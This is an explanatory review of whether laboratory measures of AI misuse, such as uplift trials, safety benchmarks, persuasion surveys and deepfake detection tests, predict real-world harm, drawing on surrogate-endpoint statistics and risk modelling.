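# Do laboratory measures of AI misuse predict real harm?

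## What laboratory proxies for misuse harm are

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, such as by defrauding people, spreading propaganda, breaking into a computer network or making a weapon. This definition follows Anderljung and Hazell's *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) and excludes accidents and incompetence. Developers and governments want to know how much misuse a new model would make possible, preferably before its release, when there is no harm yet to observe. They therefore use laboratory proxies, which are quantities that researchers measure under controlled conditions to stand for a harm they do not measure directly. Some laws now rely on such measurements too. The EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, and California and New York require public reporting of safety evaluations (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, *RCTs for Frontier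 AI Governance*, 2026).

In early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 did better than 94% of virology experts on written troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Such leads have since become routine. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% on questions about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. These scores do not show whether someone with no laboratory training could do the work with a model's help. A novice has to know what to ask, spot a wrong answer, keep cells alive for weeks and notice when a step has failed. When Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, put 153 novices in a real laboratory, those with models finished the core tasks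 no more often than those with only the internet.

For the worst misuses of AI, there is almost no real harm to count. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is little data on realised harm traceable to AI. It makes a partial exception for biological weapons, where the absence of recent attacks puts an upper limit on the estimate. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), the evidence on catastrophic risks comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement.

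More common misuses are hard to observe for different reasons. Fraud victims may be ashamed or may never notice the fraud, and even when it is discovered, the police may be unable to tell whether a model wrote the email. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI-made scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images as well documented, but with little systematic data on how common or severe they are. An experiment can't fill this gap, because a clean design would mean giving models to would-be attackers at random and counting their victims, which no ethics board would or should allow.

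So researchers measure something nearby. Most of the proxies belong to three families:

- In a detection test, people or software try to separate real images, voices or texts from AI-made ones, and their error rate stands for the deception that fakes could cause.
- In a persuasion survey, people answer questions about their views after reading a message or talking with a chatbot, and the shift in their answers stands for manipulation of voters or the public.
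- In an uplift task, people attempt something hazardous, or a harmless substitute for it, with and without a model, and the gain in performance stands for the attacks that the model would newly put within reach.

Written tests of a model on its own, like the virology questions, belong with the uplift tasks but are a step further from harm because no user takes part. Here, "uplift" means the gain in task performance from having an AI model, compared with having only other resources such as the internet. OpenAI has used the word for the improvement from one model version to the next, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). That paper avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes an improvement that a study may not find. Paskov and colleagues keep the phrase "human uplift study" but admit it is a misnomer.

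### From attempt to harm

A proxy is connected to harm only through the steps between them. Anderljung and Hazell call this sequence the "Misuse Chain", in which an actor with the necessary capabilities misuses AI, the misuse hurts people by some route, and society responds. Comparing proxies is easier if the part before society's response is divided into smaller steps.

1. An actor decides to try.
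2. The actor gets useful help from a model.
3. The actor carries out the act.
4. The act reaches a target.
5. The target comes to believe or do something different.
6. Harm follows.

The wording of the fifth link best fits fraud and propaganda. For a pathogen, the link refers to a successful infection, and for malicious code, to a compromised system.

Risk modellers put numbers on chains like this one. In the scheme of Murray and colleagues, the yearly harm from one type of attack depends on four things, which multiply:

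*harm per year = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success*

The chance that an attempt succeeds is the product of the chances of completing each step, given that the earlier steps worked. In an invented example, 200 attempts begin each year, half of them get as far as workable instructions, 4% of those succeed at the practical work, and a quarter of those reach a victim. This results in one successful attack a year. If a model gives everyone workable instructions, the number of attempts that get that far doubles. But the people who gain instructions are those who couldn't find any before, and they may also be less skilled at the practical work. If only 1% of them succeed at it, the total rises from 1 to 1.25 attacks a year. A proxy that measures only access to workable instructions would therefore show a doubling when successful attacks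 rise by a quarter.

Laboratory proxies can also underestimate harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes between a higher chance of success per attack ("efficacy uplift"), a larger number of attacks ("volume uplift"), and the ability to attack richer and better-defended victims ("target uplift"). Trials of a single task mostly measure efficacy uplift. If a model writes fraudulent emails as well as a human criminal does, at a thousandth of the cost, a test of email quality will show no uplift, but the number of frauds may still rise sharply.

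Each proxy covers part of the chain. A written test of a model covers only half of the second link, because it measures whether the model can provide help but not whether a user can get that help from it. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that models working alone on computer-based biology tasks often beat novices who were using models, so the novices were leaving much of the available help unused. An uplift task with human participants covers both halves of the second link and, if the task is physical or involves breaking into a practice system, some of the third.

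Laboratory proxies leave out the steps that follow success in the laboratory and the inputs that no model provides. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of a newly designed toxin, which is dangerous only if someone can then produce and distribute it. Some developers acknowledge this limit. Meta's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes its threat scenarios as "an essential part of the end-to-end pathway", which leaves open how likely the rest of the pathway is.

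Detection tests and persuasion surveys are near the other end of the chain. A detection test measures whether the target could tell that something was fake, which may matter for the fifth link. It doesn't measure whether anyone would have come across the fake, or whether spotting it would have changed what they did. A persuasion survey measures the "believe" half of the fifth link among people whom the researchers showed the message, so it doesn't measure reach, and it usually doesn't measure action either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that AI-generated content can change beliefs in experiments as effectively as human-written content, and also that real-world use of AI for manipulation is documented but not yet widespread. These findings are compatible because they concern different links.

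None of the three families of proxies measures how many people would attempt misuse, even though expected harm scales with the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues similarly criticize the leading developers' safety frameworks for setting thresholds for what a model can do but not for the resulting risk.

### How a trial isolates the effect of a model

The virology comparison tested models and experts on the same questions. It could not show what difference a model makes to a person, because it did not compare people who had a model with similar people who did not. Researchers measure that difference with a randomized trial, in which they assign participants by chance either to receive the thing under study or to join a control group that goes without it. In uplift trials the control group can normally still use the internet, so the comparison is with what a determined amateur could already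 do. Chance assignment makes the groups alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, even things nobody measured. Any difference at the end, beyond what luck would produce, is then due to the model. That average difference is called the treatment effect, and it can be positive, negative or zero.

Researchers account for luck with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, 5.2% of the novices with models completed the core sequence, against 6.6% of the control group. The ratio between the two rates is 0.79, and its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that models had no effect.

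In AI trials, unlike most drug trials, the control group can get access to the treatment. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that search engines now include AI output in their results and that participants can consult a chatbot at home after hours. Such access would tend to make the measured effect too small. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for replacing hypothesis tests with rich descriptions of how people work with a model, because regulators do not currently face a go/no-go decision that needs a single answer. This argument is hard to reconcile with developers' frameworks, which tie safeguards to thresholds and so need a yes-or-no answer.

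### Three kinds of validity

A well-run trial can still measure the wrong thing, or measure the right thing in a setting unlike the one that matters. A test has construct validity if it measures what people say it measures, and construct validity is often weak in AI research. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence for construct validity. But validity depends as much on the claim as on the test. The virology questions may be an excellent measure of written troubleshooting knowledge but a poor measure of the ability to guide a novice through an experiment, even if every question is sound.

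External validity is how far a result holds for other people, settings, treatments or outcomes, a definition that *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) quotes from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell. All four are concerns in misuse research. The people differ in skills and resources. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a lone amateur may gain information but lack the practical skill to use it, whereas an organised group can pool skills and equipment; state programmes may gain less in relative terms, because they start from a high level, but do more with a small improvement. The AI models, which are the treatment, also change. METR counted four new frontier models that came out while the novice trial was running.

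A bigger trial would narrow the confidence interval, but the interval covers only chance variation, not differences between settings. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) works through a case from development economics, in which a policymaker has trials of small loans from six countries and wants to predict the effect in a seventh. The countries differ in interest rates, loan sizes and promotion, and the model has nine terms for such differences. Six sites yield at most five independent comparisons between sites. At least four combinations of the nine terms therefore stay undetermined, however many borrowers each trial enrols, and the prediction has to rest on assumptions about them. An uplift trial in one laboratory is a single site, so it yields no comparison between settings.

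Ecological validity is the part of external validity that concerns how far a result from test conditions holds in the settings where people actually act. The psychologist Egon Brunswik coined the term for something narrower, the correlation between a cue and the thing it indicates, such as hair colour and a person's age. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) traces how later writers stretched the term to cover almost any resemblance to "real life", often without saying which part of life they meant. Brunswik himself recommended defining the situations to which a result should apply and then sampling from them. This is good advice for misuse research, where the people misusing a model might be a bored teenager, a fraud ring or the staff of a state laboratory.

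A test has to resemble real life in its task as well as its surroundings. Someone a researcher has asked to look for fakes is doing a different task from someone scrolling through a phone. Where a test differs from real life, the direction of the error is not obvious. The novices in the laboratory trial had free use of a fully equipped facility and models with the safety classifiers switched off, advantages an attacker might lack. But 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image to them, though images may help users find out why an experiment failed, and a more practised user might have got further. One of the trial's organisers, giving personal conclusions in a post for METR, writes that it is not yet known whether such trials overstate or understate what AI does outside them.

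## How a proxy can be tested against harm

Medical researchers have faced the same uncertainty for decades. It can take years to find out whether a treatment helps people live longer. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of early HER2-positive breast cancer, in which about 13 years pass before a fifth of patients have died, but only about six before a fifth have relapsed or died. A trial that counts relapses as well as deaths can therefore finish in about half the time. Researchers call an early measurement used in place of the outcome that matters to patients a surrogate endpoint.

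*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives an example of the "surrogate paradox", in which a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and the treatment still makes the outcome worse. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra beats from the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die of heart problems, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial took patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed and randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or encainide had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), as the medical digest Journal Watch reported.

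### Prentice's criteria

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate can replace the true outcome in a trial only if a test for an effect of treatment on the surrogate is also a valid test for an effect on the outcome (quoted in *Informed decision‐making*). *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks this definition into four criteria. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, and let P(T | Z) be the distribution of outcomes among people who received a given treatment.

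1. The treatment affects the outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
2. The treatment affects the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
3. The outcome depends on the surrogate: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. For people with the same surrogate result, the treatment makes no further difference to the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The fourth criterion is the hardest to meet, because the treatment must affect the outcome only through the surrogate. Extra beats did not meet it in the case of the heart drugs. If the drugs had affected the risk of death only by reducing extra beats, the patients taking them should have died less often than the others.

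In an uplift trial, Z is access to a model, S is finishing the laboratory task and T is a later attack. The fourth criterion requires that two people who have both finished the task, one with a model and one without, be equally likely to go on to cause harm. Their chances may differ, because the person who relied on the model may be unable to cope when something unexpected goes wrong, or may keep getting its help with steps the trial left out. There have been almost no attacks, so nobody can check whether they do. Even a proxy that met the criteria might not stay valid, because each new model is a new intervention, and a marker can meet the criteria for one intervention and fail them for another.

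Even in medicine, the criteria are of limited use in practice, though conceptually important, according to the 2024 guideline *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*. Checking the fourth criterion requires estimating how much of a treatment's effect passes through the surrogate, which takes untestable assumptions. An accepted alternative is to compare many trials.

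### Predicting people and predicting interventions

People often confuse two kinds of association between a surrogate and an outcome, which Buyse and colleagues call individual-level and trial-level surrogacy. Individual-level surrogacy means that patients who do well on the surrogate also tend to do well on the outcome. Trial-level surrogacy means that treatments that improve the surrogate more also tend to improve the outcome more. An individual-level association helps a doctor tell which patients are in danger, but predicting what a new treatment will do requires a trial-level association.

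The main example concerns breast cancer patients who receive drugs before surgery. Some have a "complete response", meaning the surgeon finds no cancer left in the tissue. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with a complete response relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet treatments that produced more complete responses did not reliably delay relapse or death. Differences between trials in the treatment's effect on complete response explained only 3% of the differences in its effect on relapse or death (95% interval 0 to 25%).

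An invented misuse example shows how both findings can be true. Of 1,000 people who attempt a hazardous procedure, 200 have practical experience and 800 have none. 40% of the experienced people and 5% of the others succeed, a total of 120, and within each group success does not depend on written test scores. Without a model, 150 of the experienced people and 60 of the others pass the written test. Model A raises those numbers to 180 and 420, and model B raises them to 190 and 700, but neither model changes anyone's practical skill.

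| | Pass the test | Success rate among those who pass | Success rate among those who fail | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 210 | 30% | 7% | 120 |
| Model A | 600 | 16% | 7% | 120 |
| Model B | 890 | 12% | 8% | 120 |

In every row, people who pass the written test are more likely to succeed at the procedure, because more of them are experienced. This correlation among individuals doesn't show that a model that raises the number of passes will also raise the number of successes. Model B more than quadruples the passes and adds no successes. Persuasion research has a similar problem, because the messages that shift attitudes most are not necessarily the ones that shift action most.

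Buyse and colleagues offer three explanations for such a mismatch. One, as in the example, is that a hidden trait drives both the test result and the outcome. Another is that a treatment can affect the outcome without acting through the surrogate. The explanation they consider most important is that doctors react to what they see. A patient whose tumour has not disappeared may get stronger treatment after surgery, which can make up the difference.

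AI developers also act on proxy results. If a model does well on a hazardous task, its developer may add safeguards before release, so the highest-scoring models may not cause the most harm even if the test measures a real danger. A weak correlation between scores and incidents across released models would therefore be poor evidence that the test is useless, because effective safeguards could also produce it.

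Some surrogates pass the trial-level test. In HER2-positive breast cancer, treatment's effect on relapses explained 85% of the variation in its effect on survival. But such a relationship can weaken. In advanced colorectal cancer, treatment's effect on tumour progression explained 98% of the variation in its effect on survival in ten early trials, but only 46% in a later analysis of 22 trials. Buyse and colleagues link the decline to the growing number of treatments available after the cancer progresses. A misuse proxy could lose its value in the same way if defences improve later in the chain.

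### Multiplying along the chain

The formula from Murray and colleagues has one term for the damage per successful attack. Dividing that term into three makes it easier to see which part a given proxy covers:

*expected harm = attempts × chance of success × reach × effect × severity*

Reach is the number of people exposed to a successful act. Effect is the share of them whose beliefs, behaviour or health change as a result, and severity is the damage to each person affected. A persuasion survey estimates something like effect, and an uplift trial estimates part of the chance of success. Because the terms multiply, a large change in one barely changes the total harm if another is close to zero.

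An attack's chance of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each step, and a model's help raises that chance much more at some steps than at others. Suppose an attacker without AI completes three steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05. The attack then succeeds 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.25% of the time. A model that makes the first step certain raises this to 2.5%, a gain of about a tenth, while one that raises the last step's probability from 0.05 to 0.5 increases the chance of success tenfold, to 22.5%.

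Perfecting a step that now succeeds with probability *p* multiplies the overall chance of success by 1/*p*, the step's headroom. In the example, the headroom is 1.1 for the first step, 2 for the second and 20 for the third. A model could therefore answer every question about the first step correctly and add almost nothing to the danger. A rise from 5% to 10% at the last step would double the danger, and a small trial could easily miss it. The novice trial by Hong and colleagues, for instance, could not rule out a doubling.

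*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) recommends breaking each threat into steps and looking for the bottleneck. Its example of a bottleneck is moving through a large codebase, which attackers might rarely manage without a model. No cybersecurity benchmark at the time linked particular scores to particular threats.

Multiplying the success rates of each step gives the exact overall rate only if each rate is measured among people who completed the earlier steps. Researchers who test each step separately, with different participants, usually measure a different rate. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half complete each step 10% of the time. The average success rate for each step is 50%, which suggests that 25% of attackers complete both. The true figure is 41%, because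 the people who complete the first step are mostly skilled.

Retries are another source of error. An attacker who succeeds 5% of the time and can try 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one success if the tries are independent. But if the first try failed because of something the attacker doesn't understand, the next 19 may fail too. The number of attempts and the chance of success can also affect each other. More people may try an attack if it becomes easier, but many attempts may alert defenders and make each one less likely to succeed. A model may also help at several steps of an attack. If it doubles the success rate at each of three difficult steps, successful attacks rise eightfold, but a test of any one step shows only a doubling.

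### How laboratory effects fare in the field

Misuse researchers have measured few of these terms in the field, but social scientists have often measured the same effect both in a laboratory and outside it. Their comparisons are relevant to the trial-level question of whether treatments with larger effects in the laboratory also have larger effects in the field.

The broadest comparison of laboratory and field results is *Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012), which covers 217 pairs of effects from 82 meta-analyses in psychology. Laboratory and field effects had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship and 0 none. The correlation was 0.89 in industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, but only 0.53 in social psychology. The average laboratory effect was almost exactly as large as the average field effect, so laboratory studies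 did not exaggerate effects overall. But individual pairs often differed substantially. The differences within pairs had a standard deviation of 0.18, about as large as the average effect of 0.17.

In 30 of 215 cases, the field effect had the opposite sign from the laboratory effect, and 21 of these reversals came from social psychology. Mitchell suggests this is partly because that discipline has many small effects. Small laboratory effects changed sign 22.7% of the time and large ones 2.6%. Some of these reversals must be due to chance, since a little noise can change the sign of an estimate near zero. Even so, a small laboratory effect is weak evidence of the direction of a field effect, let alone its size. Mitchell told the Association for Psychological Science that external validity has to be judged "finding by finding, setting by setting".

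Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, were stricter about what counted as a match. They began with about 80 papers, mostly from political science and economics, and kept 12 pairs of experiments that researchers had explicitly compared. These yielded 21 pairs of treatment effects, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the laboratory and field results. The agreement surprised them because some of the pairs were not very similar. In one pair, the laboratory experiment measured how many computer mazes people solved, and the field experiment measured how fast children ran in a playground.

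That figure has several limitations. One of the 12 pairs of studies, on the effects of newspapers, measured 17 outcomes, but the main analysis includes only one. Including all 17 lowers the correlation to 0.56. Researchers may also be more likely to publish pairs whose results agree closely. Coppock and Green illustrate the possible effect with eight invented pairs, where leaving out two raises the correlation from 0.14 to 0.76. Nine of the 12 field studies measured outcomes immediately, so they provide little evidence about effects that take weeks to appear. A rank correlation also ignores the size of effects, so it could still be perfect if every effect were a tenth as large in the field as in the laboratory.

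*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compares the size of nudges' effects in two sets of trials. Nudges are small changes, such as a clearer letter or a reminder, that leave people's options and financial incentives alone. In 26 trials from academic journals, nudges raised the share of people who did what the organisers wanted by an average of 8.7 percentage points. In 126 trials by two US "nudge units", which test such changes for government agencies, the average increase was 1.4 points.

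This comparison is between published academic trials and a complete record of government trials, not between laboratory and field, so it does not prove that effects shrink by five-sixths in the real world. The published trials were much smaller, with a median of 484 people per treatment group against 10,006, and a small trial reaches statistical significance only if its estimate happens to be large. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that academic trials without a significant result were ten times less likely to be published. Correcting for this lowers the academic average to 3.9 points and removes about two-thirds of the gap between the two averages. Most of the rest comes from differences in the nudges, such as more face-to-face contact in the academic trials.

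This selection affects estimates of a deflator, the fraction of a laboratory effect that remains in the field. Experts have supplied deflators for campaign advertising. Dividing 1.4 by 8.7 gives a deflator of 0.16, which would shrink a laboratory effect far too much if the result had not gone through the same selection. Experience may help people estimate field effects. When asked to predict the average effect in the government trials, the median nudge practitioner said 1.95 points and the median academic said 4.0.

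### From benchmark scores to deployment risk

AI researchers have recently begun to propose conversions of their own. Most safety benchmarks report how often a model refuses, or fails to refuse, a fixed set of harmful requests. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% relied mainly on pass/fail proportions of this kind. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms. As a first correction, the review suggests weighting each failure rate by how common such requests are:

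*calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use*

The table applies this formula to Claude 3 Haiku, a model from early 2024. The refusal rates come from the AIR 2024 benchmark, and the prevalence figures come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real chatbot conversations.

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Estimated failures per 100,000 queries |
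|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |

The refusal rates differ by at most about 17 percentage points, but the estimated frequencies differ by a factor of about a thousand. The calculation assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, which may be more blatant than what people actually type. Any fault in the benchmark also affects the estimates. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) compared five safety benchmarks and found that scores depended on the test protocol. Construct validity held for concrete kinds of harm but failed substantially for those that depend on norms or context.

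Harm depends on severity as well as frequency, so Yu and colleagues add severity and work through a copyright example. They imagine a platform with 1,000 daily users and 3.65 million queries a year. On the benchmark they use, GPT-4 Turbo failed on 0.6% of copyright prompts written to get round its refusals. Multiplying the yearly queries by this failure rate, a 1% share of such prompts in real use, a 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to legal liability, and a typical award of $31,591 gives an expected cost of roughly $10,000 a year.

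Yu and colleagues present this as an illustration, and several of its inputs are themselves proxies. Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of evasive prompts that concern copyright, so the calculation uses the share of evasive prompts on any subject. The 0.2% is the number of US copyright lawsuits divided by the number of takedown notices, most of which presumably have nothing to do with AI. The award figure is a more serious problem because it is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to rare, enormous awards. An expected cost requires the ordinary average, which is about 13 times higher if awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread that Yu and colleagues report. For a harm with more extreme tails, such as a pandemic, the error could be far larger.

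Some critics reject the whole approach. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe's argument that AI failures arise from interactions between people, institutions and software, which a product of separate probabilities does not capture. They reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same difficulty, and that engineers in those fields use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the largest contributors to risk. This is a fair defence of using the method to set priorities, but a much weaker defence of basing a pass/fail threshold on the result.

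When data are missing, modellers ask experts for estimates. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, nine cybersecurity specialists estimated how a given level of benchmark performance would change the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they cause. A simulation then drew repeatedly from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of total risk. The distribution shows how uncertain the experts are, but it cannot be used to detect a mistake they all share.

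Even the failure rate is hard to measure when it is low. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how strongly a clean test, one with no harmful outputs, supports a lower failure rate over a higher one. Suppose a model produces harmful output either once in 1,000 prompts or half as often. A clean run of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of happening at the higher rate and a 77% chance at the lower, so it barely distinguishes them. If both rates are ten times higher, the same clean run is about 14 times as likely at the lower rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 prompts, even 100,000 clean prompts would not double the odds in favour of the lower rate.

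Rates that low still matter at scale. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the number of queries. At one failure per 100,000 queries, that gives 10,000 failures in a billion. Kaur argues for tests that better distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones, rather than bigger tests. If a skilled attack would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one, a single failed attempt provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts in the 1-in-1,000 case. This calculation requires knowing both success rates.

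Developers can check some predictions against what happens after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a new model continues conversations that real users had with its predecessor, and researchers count the bad responses. For OpenAI's GPT-5 series, the method correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common in 84% of categories. In six of nine categories of disallowed content, it also estimated the rate of misbehaviour more accurately than a set of deliberately challenging prompts did. This is close to a trial-level test, because it compares changes in the proxy and the outcome from one model to the next. But the outcome covers only what the model wrote, so the test doesn't show what people did with it.

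Extending the check to harm would require records of attempts, victims and losses, and a measure of how much people used each model. Much of the usage data belongs to the companies that develop the models. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five benchmark developers for *Between Rigor and Reality* and found them unsure how to deal with threats to external validity. The paper calls for more open communication between academic researchers and companies. Incident counts alone are not enough, because a model with more users will appear in more incidents even if it is no more dangerous. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) draws a comparison with self-driving cars, where severe crashes are so rare that showing a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

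## Tests of whether people and software can spot AI fakes

Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026), in *DF26*, ran a typical detection test with videos of people speaking in public. It went as follows:

1. The researchers collected real clips and used seven video generators to make fakes of the same scenes. They cut every clip to five seconds and removed the sound.
2. Each participant saw 30 clips in random order. Half were fake, but the instructions did not give the proportion. Ten clips came from the new collection and 20 from two others, for comparison.
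3. Participants could replay each clip up to ten times. They then had to choose "real" or "fake", which makes this a forced choice.
4. The researchers compared the answers with the truth, separately for real and fake clips.

An estimated 118 volunteers took part, mostly students at technical universities.

### Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and d′

Sensitivity is the share of fakes that people call fake, and specificity is the share of real items that they call real. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, so it depends on the share of items that are fake. In the DF26 test, sensitivity was 52.6% and specificity was 76.0%, which gives an accuracy of 64.3% if half the clips are fake. Someone who calls every clip real would have an accuracy of 50% in that case, and 99% if only one clip in a hundred is fake.

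A more suspicious person will catch more fakes but also reject more real items, without being any better at telling them apart. Signal detection theory separates ability from suspicion. It assumes that each item gives the viewer a stronger or weaker impression of being fake, and that the viewer answers "fake" when the impression passes some threshold. The impressions follow one bell curve for real items and another, shifted curve for fakes. The index d′ ("d-prime") is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations:

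*d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)*

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0. A d′ of 0 means performance no better than guessing. When half the items are fake and the threshold favors neither answer, a d′ of 1 gives 69% accuracy and a d′ of 3 gives 93%. For DF26, the formula gives 0.07 − (−0.71), or about 0.8.

Judges with similar accuracy can differ widely in d′. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, gave AI models the same face portraits that people had judged in an earlier study. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and adults in their twenties both scored about 89%, but the model's d′ was 3.4 and the young adults' was roughly 2.4. The model caught every fake but also called 23% of the real photographs fake, which lowered its accuracy to the young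 adults' level.

The index can also show whether training works. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, a 2026 study, the analysts' d′ rose by 0.36 after training, so they had become better at telling AI images from real ones. They trained on 50 AI images and only seven real ones, which might have taught them to answer "fake" more often, but their threshold did not change significantly.

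In some tests, people see a real and a fake item side by side and pick the fake. A general tendency to answer "real" or "fake" matters less in this format, although people may still favour the item on one side (*Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations*, 2022).

### Results for earlier fakes

Diel and colleagues (2024), in *As good as chance*, pooled results from 56 papers with 86,155 participants. They last searched for studies in October 2024, so their figures show how well people spotted fakes made by then.

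| Medium | Pooled accuracy | Interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38.2 to 83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8 to 66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1 to 64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4 to 65.9% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 48.9 to 62.1% | 67 |

Every interval includes 50%, and Diel and colleagues conclude that people perform at chance. The intervals for single media are too wide to establish this. The audio interval, for example, ranges from worse than guessing to five correct answers in six. *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found almost the same average, 56.1%, in 36 studies of still faces, but concluded that people do better than chance. Whichever conclusion is right, a detection rate this close to 50% offers little protection.

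According to *Is this real?*, accuracy on fake videos has ranged from 58% to 89% across studies. Training, feedback and AI assistance raised the pooled accuracy to 65.1% in the analysis by Diel and colleagues. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) found that short lessons could improve detection of fake images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing trust in real ones.

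### Results for current generators

The two comparison collections in the DF26 experiment consist largely of face swaps and animated faces. People caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in those collections, but only 52.6% of the fully generated videos in the third. They recognised real clips about equally well in all three, so a general drop in suspicion does not explain the lower rate. Detection also varied widely between generators.

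| Generator | Made from | Fakes caught | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine 1.0 | Text | 76.5% | 1.4 |
| Kling 3.0 | Text | 58.5% | 0.9 |
| Veo 3.1 | Text | 47.5% | 0.6 |
| LTX 2.3 | Text | 45.4% | 0.6 |
| Wan 2.2 | A real first frame | 33.6% | 0.3 |
| LTX 2.3 | A real first frame | 25.2% | 0.0 |

People called 24.0% of real clips fake, and the d′ values here use that rate. They called the last group of LTX clips fake at almost the same rate, so they could not tell those clips from real footage. Each percentage is based on 107 to 132 answers for most of these generators, and on 97 for LTX from text, so it could be off by about nine points in either direction.

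In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) also started from real frames, taken from footage of wars, disasters and other emergencies. Reviewers identified 68.6% of the fakes from open-source generators and 52.9% of those from closed ones. They identified 40.7% of the fakes from Seedance 2.0.

Starting from a real image can make a fake video easier to spot. In *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026), which used historical footage, film scenes and nature videos, participants recognised 79% of the clips that generators had animated from an image but only 43% of those made from text. A ranking of techniques based on talking-head videos may therefore not apply to other subjects.

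For still images, accuracy depends heavily on how researchers choose the items. In the earlier study by Kim and colleagues, 1,667 adults judged 85% of portraits correctly. The portraits included fakes that ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 made in July 2025. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) deliberately used difficult cases from Midjourney, and 165 users averaged 54%. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), researchers screened AI videos for realism, tested 58 real and fake candidates on 100 people, and used each one's measured difficulty to help choose the final 42.

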